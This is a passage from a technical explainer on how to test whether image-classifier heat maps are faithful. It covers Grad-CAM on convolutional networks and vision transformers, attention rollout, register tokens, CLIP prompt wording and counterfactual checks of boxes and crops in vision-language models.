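Researchers can also train a network on what it should do when the evidence is missing. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, did this for programs that write captions. Such a program may write "man" because it sees a snowboard, or "woman" because it sees a kitchen. The researchers covered each person in the training pictures with the picture's average colour and penalised the difference

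|P("woman") − P("man")|,

so that the program would be undecided when nobody was visible. On the uncovered pictures they added a second penalty, which for a picture of a woman is P("man") / P("woman"). If the program gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, this penalty is 0.4. It would fall if "man" became less likely, even if the probability moved to "person", so the program can stay neutral when it is unsure.

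The ordinary program confused men and women in 12.8% of cases on a test set with about three men for every woman, and in 19.3% on a set with equal numbers. Burns and colleagues report that their method made fewer errors and produced captions with a ratio of women to men closer to the truth. The lower error makes it less likely that the program trained with their method learned to be undecided only when it saw a blank silhouette, and still used the snowboard otherwise.

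They used Grad-CAM only after training, in a pointing game, and found that the heatmap's peak fell on the person more often. They kept it out of training because they considered explaining a network's decisions an unsolved problem. This also makes the map better evidence, because once training has rewarded a network for a good map, a good map is little evidence of anything else.

### Controls for a convincing result

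A higher accuracy after training with regions has several possible causes, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Comparison | What an equal gain would mean |
|---|---|
| The same penalty with random or reversed regions | The location of the regions didn't matter |
| A penalty that uses no regions | Weakening the old habits was enough |
| Hiding parts of the picture at random | The network only needed more varied pictures |
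| The corrected regions without the penalty | Better data explain the gain |

Researchers should tune each comparison method as carefully as the method being tested and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. They should also report results on ordinary and shifted tests separately, and break them down by type of question or picture. The gains of HINT and SCR turned out to come mainly from yes-or-no questions, which made them look far less like better use of the picture.

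The test should also be impossible to pass by using the old shortcut or its opposite. For a husky classifier trained with outlines of the dogs, the test should include huskies and wolves on both snow and grass, in equal numbers. A test with only huskies on snow and wolves on grass would reward a classifier that had learned to associate snow with huskies. If the classifier does well on all four combinations, and much better than one trained with random outlines, the outlines have probably taught it to use the animal, even if its heat map still highlights some of the snow.

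## Do the checks carry over to transformers and vision-language models?

Grad-CAM assumes that each number in a feature map comes from the corresponding part of the picture, which is roughly true of convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and mix information between them, so by the last layers the numbers stored for a patch of snow may contain information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. Grad-CAM can still produce a map for such a network, but it is harder to say what a highlighted patch means.

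### How patches exchange information

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*. It also adds a *class token*, which belongs to no patch and which it uses to compute the class scores at the end.

In every layer, each token gathers information from all the others through *attention*. The network computes how well the token matches each of the others and turns the matches into weights aᵢ that sum to one. The token then receives

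Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a list of numbers computed from token i. A convolutional cell's receptive field grows layer by layer, but a patch can receive information from the opposite corner of the picture in the very first layer.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) points out that this sum would give each patch's exact contribution if every token still described only its own patch. Each patch would add its own term to the class token, and the final linear layer would turn that term into a share of the class score, as in CAM. The paper presents a transformer that comes close to this, in which patches don't exchange information through attention and only the class token collects it. However, the network averages two-by-two blocks of neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, and the map then divides each block's share equally among its patches.

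The shares add up to the score, but they don't predict what happens when a patch changes. The attention weights must sum to one, so if the snow patches get less weight, the other patches get more. The design also reduces accuracy somewhat and requires a new network, so it can't be used to check an existing transformer.

### Background patches that describe the whole picture

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a large transformer trained on pictures without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens had unusually large values. They mostly lay in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. To find out what these outliers contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers that saw only one token at a time:

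| What the classifier predicts | From an ordinary patch | From an outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A single outlier token, typically from plain background, was enough to identify the type of aircraft in 79% of pictures. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network takes patches that hold little information of their own and reuses them to store information about the whole picture.

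This can make a heat map misleading. If the map marks the snow behind a husky, the network may be relying on the snow, or it may have stored information about the dog there. Heat on the dog could likewise come from information about the snow.

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by training the networks with a few added empty tokens, called *registers*. The outliers disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect in an already trained network by editing the few neurons that create the outliers.

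In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results for DINOv2. They also found that a network's size alone doesn't determine whether it has outliers. A small version of OpenCLIP, which is trained on pictures with captions, had about as many outliers as a larger version, or more. In PVT, a transformer that merges patches as it goes, an outlier token predicted the class less accurately than an ordinary one (63.5% against 69.3%). Finding out whether a network's background patches store global information therefore requires testing that network.

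Registers make maps look cleaner, but don't necessarily make them more faithful. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) let the class token in DINOv2's last layer gather information only from patches or only from registers. In the two smaller versions of the model, the patches alone gave nearly the normal output. In the two larger versions they did not, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one picture, the part of the output that came from the patches had almost no similarity to the whole (−0.009, where 1 means the same direction), though Lappe and Giese say the gap is not this large for every picture.

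Rescaling an attention map hides how much attention went to registers. If the class token puts 90% of its attention on registers, 8% on the dog and 2% on the snow, a map of the patches shows the dog four times as hot as the snow and leaves out the 90%.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) attribute the problem to training. A label for the whole picture doesn't specify where the object is, so the network can use background patches as a shortcut to represent the whole scene. Their method limits how much these patches contribute to the class token. According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), registers may also not be enough for the largest training runs.

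### Grad-CAM on patches

Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer requires setting aside the class token and arranging the patch tokens in their original grid. In ViT-B/16 each token has 768 numbers, so the first number of every token forms one 14 by 14 feature map, the second forms another, and so on. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a convolutional network.

The choice of layer matters even more in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch token after the last attention layer can't affect the score. The gradients for the patch tokens are therefore all zero there, and the Grad-CAM map is blank. To avoid this, users usually take the tokens just before the last attention layer.

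*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each layer where one could apply Grad-CAM, and two ways to compute the weights. Across ViT-B/16's 12 layers, that makes 144 different maps, any of which someone could call "Grad-CAM". For one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings and some looked almost inverted. Someone who tried several could easily pick one that highlighted the dog.

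Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a similar method on transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had described an adaptation, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample came from a limited set of publishers, but so few papers documented the adaptation that many published maps probably can't be reproduced from the text.

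### Following attention or following the score

*Attention rollout* uses the attention weights instead of gradients. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer, but by then the patches have already mixed. Rollout tries to undo the mixing by multiplying the weights of all the layers:

Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁.

Here Aₗ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the layer's attention heads. I is the identity matrix, in which each token keeps only its own content, and R₀ = I.

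For example, suppose the snow patch attends only to the dog patch in the first layer, and the class token attends only to the snow patch in the second. In each layer, every other token attends only to itself. The last layer's map highlights only the snow. In rollout, the snow patch counts as half snow and half dog after the first layer, so the final scores are 0.25 for the snow, 0.25 for the dog and 0.5 for the class token.

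Rollout assumes the fixed half-and-half split, but a real layer may change a token a lot or hardly at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated rather than theoretically justified. Rollout also ignores what the tokens contain and which class the user asks about, so its maps for "husky" and "wolf" are identical, as with Eigen-CAM.

*Relevance propagation* starts from one class score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, back to the image patches. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adapted it to transformers to get a separate map for each class. A recent version, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product aᵢvᵢ equally between the attention weight aᵢ and the content vᵢ. This preserves the total, but the equal split is a convention, so a different rule could give a different map.

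Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ViT-B/16, the hottest point fell inside the object's box in 93% of pictures with Grad-CAM, 83% with AttnLRP and 64% with rollout. A random point would do so in about 60%, because the boxes were large. Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Hottest point in the box | Share of heat in the outline | Agreement with the effect of covering pixels |
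|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.052 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a cheaper form of attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.114 |

Grad-CAM located objects almost as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, but its ViT-B/16 maps had almost no relation to the measured effects of covering pixels. The last column is noisy, and Nishankar and colleagues call that measure inconclusive for ranking methods.

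### The wafer-inspection audit

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests explanation maps for networks that classify images of silicon wafers. Each image is 64 pixels wide and shows which chips are defective, and the network names the pattern they form, such as a ring or a scratch. The paper uses Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks and on Swin-Tiny, and rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer.

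The convolutional networks' maps were close to useless. On ResNet-18, nearly the same blob covered the upper left corner of every example shown, whatever the defect. On DenseNet-121, the blob was usually in a lower corner, and some maps were blank. Yet both networks had a balanced accuracy (the average over the nine classes) of about 90%. ViT-Tiny reached only 80%, but its rollout maps varied from wafer to wafer and often followed the defects.

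Jia and colleagues then ran deletion tests, in which a lower area is better. They also tested RISE, which covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and uses nothing from inside the network:

| Network and its map | Deleted pixels set to background | Deleted pixels blurred | RISE, set to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
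| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

Deleting pixels in random order gave scores of 0.498 for ResNet-18, 0.508 for DenseNet-121 and 0.480 for ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM was therefore no better than chance on the convolutional networks, while rollout was much better than chance on ViT-Tiny.

Jia and colleagues explain this with what they call the native-readout hypothesis, that an explanation is more faithful the more closely it follows the network's own computation from image to output. Rollout uses the attention weights through which a transformer passes information, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. In support, they report that Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored only 0.492 and the last layer's attention alone scored 0.367.

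The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. The example Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank, as expected if it was computed from patch tokens after the last layer where tokens exchange information. A blank map doesn't rank pixels, so a score close to chance shows little about gradients in general.

The coarse grid may also explain much of Grad-CAM's failure. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 64-pixel image to a two-by-two grid, so a single highlighted cell covers a whole corner of the image. ViT-Tiny's rollout has a 16-by-16 grid. ResNet-18 also ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM uses the network's own weights and is unlikely to differ much from how the network computes its class score.

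RISE, which doesn't use the network's internal computations, beat every other method. Rollout lost its lead when the researchers blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to background. They argue that blurring can leave part of a compact defect visible, which is plausible, but the result still depends on how the deleted pixels are filled.

In a second test, on photographs of manufactured objects with defects, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 had the best deletion area of these maps (0.413) and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst (0.770). Rollout still overlapped the true defects best, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.141 or less for the others. Jia and colleagues don't claim a universal ranking. Their advice to compare every map with a random order and with RISE doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

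### When the class is a sentence

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one network for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and CLIP scores a picture and a text by how closely their lists match. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a husky", and picks the label with the highest score. Grad-CAM can compute its map from this score, but Eshghi and colleagues note that the map then depends on how the sentence is worded.

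A small example shows how. Suppose the dog contributes (2, 0) to the picture's list and the snow contributes (0, 2). We multiply these by each sentence's numbers and add up, leaving out the rescaling that CLIP also does:

| Sentence | Its numbers | From the dog | From the snow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a husky" | (1, 0.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| "a husky in the snow" | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
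| "a wolf" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Adding "in the snow" to the sentence spreads the heat evenly over the dog and the snow, even though the network and the picture haven't changed. A check should therefore use the sentences the classifier uses in practice.

The check should also compare the candidate labels. Given the choice between "a husky" and "a wolf", the classifier picks "a wolf". The maps for both labels are hottest on the dog, but the dog adds 0.4 more to the score for "husky" than to the score for "wolf", while the snow adds 0.8 more to the score for "wolf". Only a map of the difference between the two scores would show that the snow decided the label.

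Other vision-language models let words attend directly to patches, which gives each word its own map. Wall and colleagues made such maps for BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption fits a picture, and found that changing either the word or the layer could move the highlighted region considerably. A map for "dog" shows which patches supported the match through that word, but it does not fully explain why the model accepted the caption.

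Models that write their answers raise a further problem, because they produce one word at a time and each word has its own score. If a model writes "a sled dog, probably a husky", the user would want the map for "husky". But the words "sled dog" already make "husky" likely, so the picture may affect that word less than it affected the earlier ones.

### Boxes and crops before the answer

Some vision-language models write the coordinates of a box before they answer a question, and others crop the picture and examine the enlarged crop. R-CNN also chose a rectangle and then classified its contents, but the original version computed its label only from the crop and a narrow border around it. A vision-language model usually still has the whole picture when it answers, so it may draw a box around a dog and still base its answer on the surrounding snow.

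Grad-CAM computes its heat map from the network's internal values, however imperfectly, whereas a vision-language model produces a stated box in the same way as the rest of its text. If training rewards correct answers and well-placed boxes separately, the model can learn to produce both without making one depend on the other.

We can test whether an answer depends on the contents of the box by replacing the husky with a wolf in a similar pose and leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer is still "husky", the model isn't relying on the animal's appearance. Earlier question-answering models that worked on Faster R-CNN's regions often failed this kind of test.

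We need a separate test for whether the box itself guides the answer. We can leave the picture unchanged, edit the coordinates the model has written so that they mark an empty patch of snow, and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the dog, but it didn't need the box to find it. For a model that crops the picture, we can instead supply a crop from the wrong place.

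If the model has already written something like "the animal is standing in deep snow", removing the whole picture after cropping doesn't restore R-CNN's guarantee, because those words carry information from outside the crop into the answer. The tester would have to remove them too, or start again with only the crop and the question.

A model can also choose the right box and still answer wrongly, possibly because the image it receives lacks detail. Suppose a photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and the question is about the name on a collar tag 40 pixels wide. When the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels wide for the network, the tag is between 4 and 5 pixels wide, a fraction of one patch. A heat map or box could mark the right patch even though the letters are no longer readable. If a crop 400 pixels wide is shrunk to 224 pixels instead, the tag is about 22 pixels wide.

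Giving the model the correct crop helps find the cause of a wrong answer. If the answer becomes right, the model probably lacked detail or the surroundings misled it. Covering the surroundings without enlarging the tag would separate these two explanations. If the answer stays wrong even though a person can read the name in the crop, the model may be unable to read it, or may be basing its answer on the wording of the question. Changing the name on the tag would show whether the answer depends on the tag.
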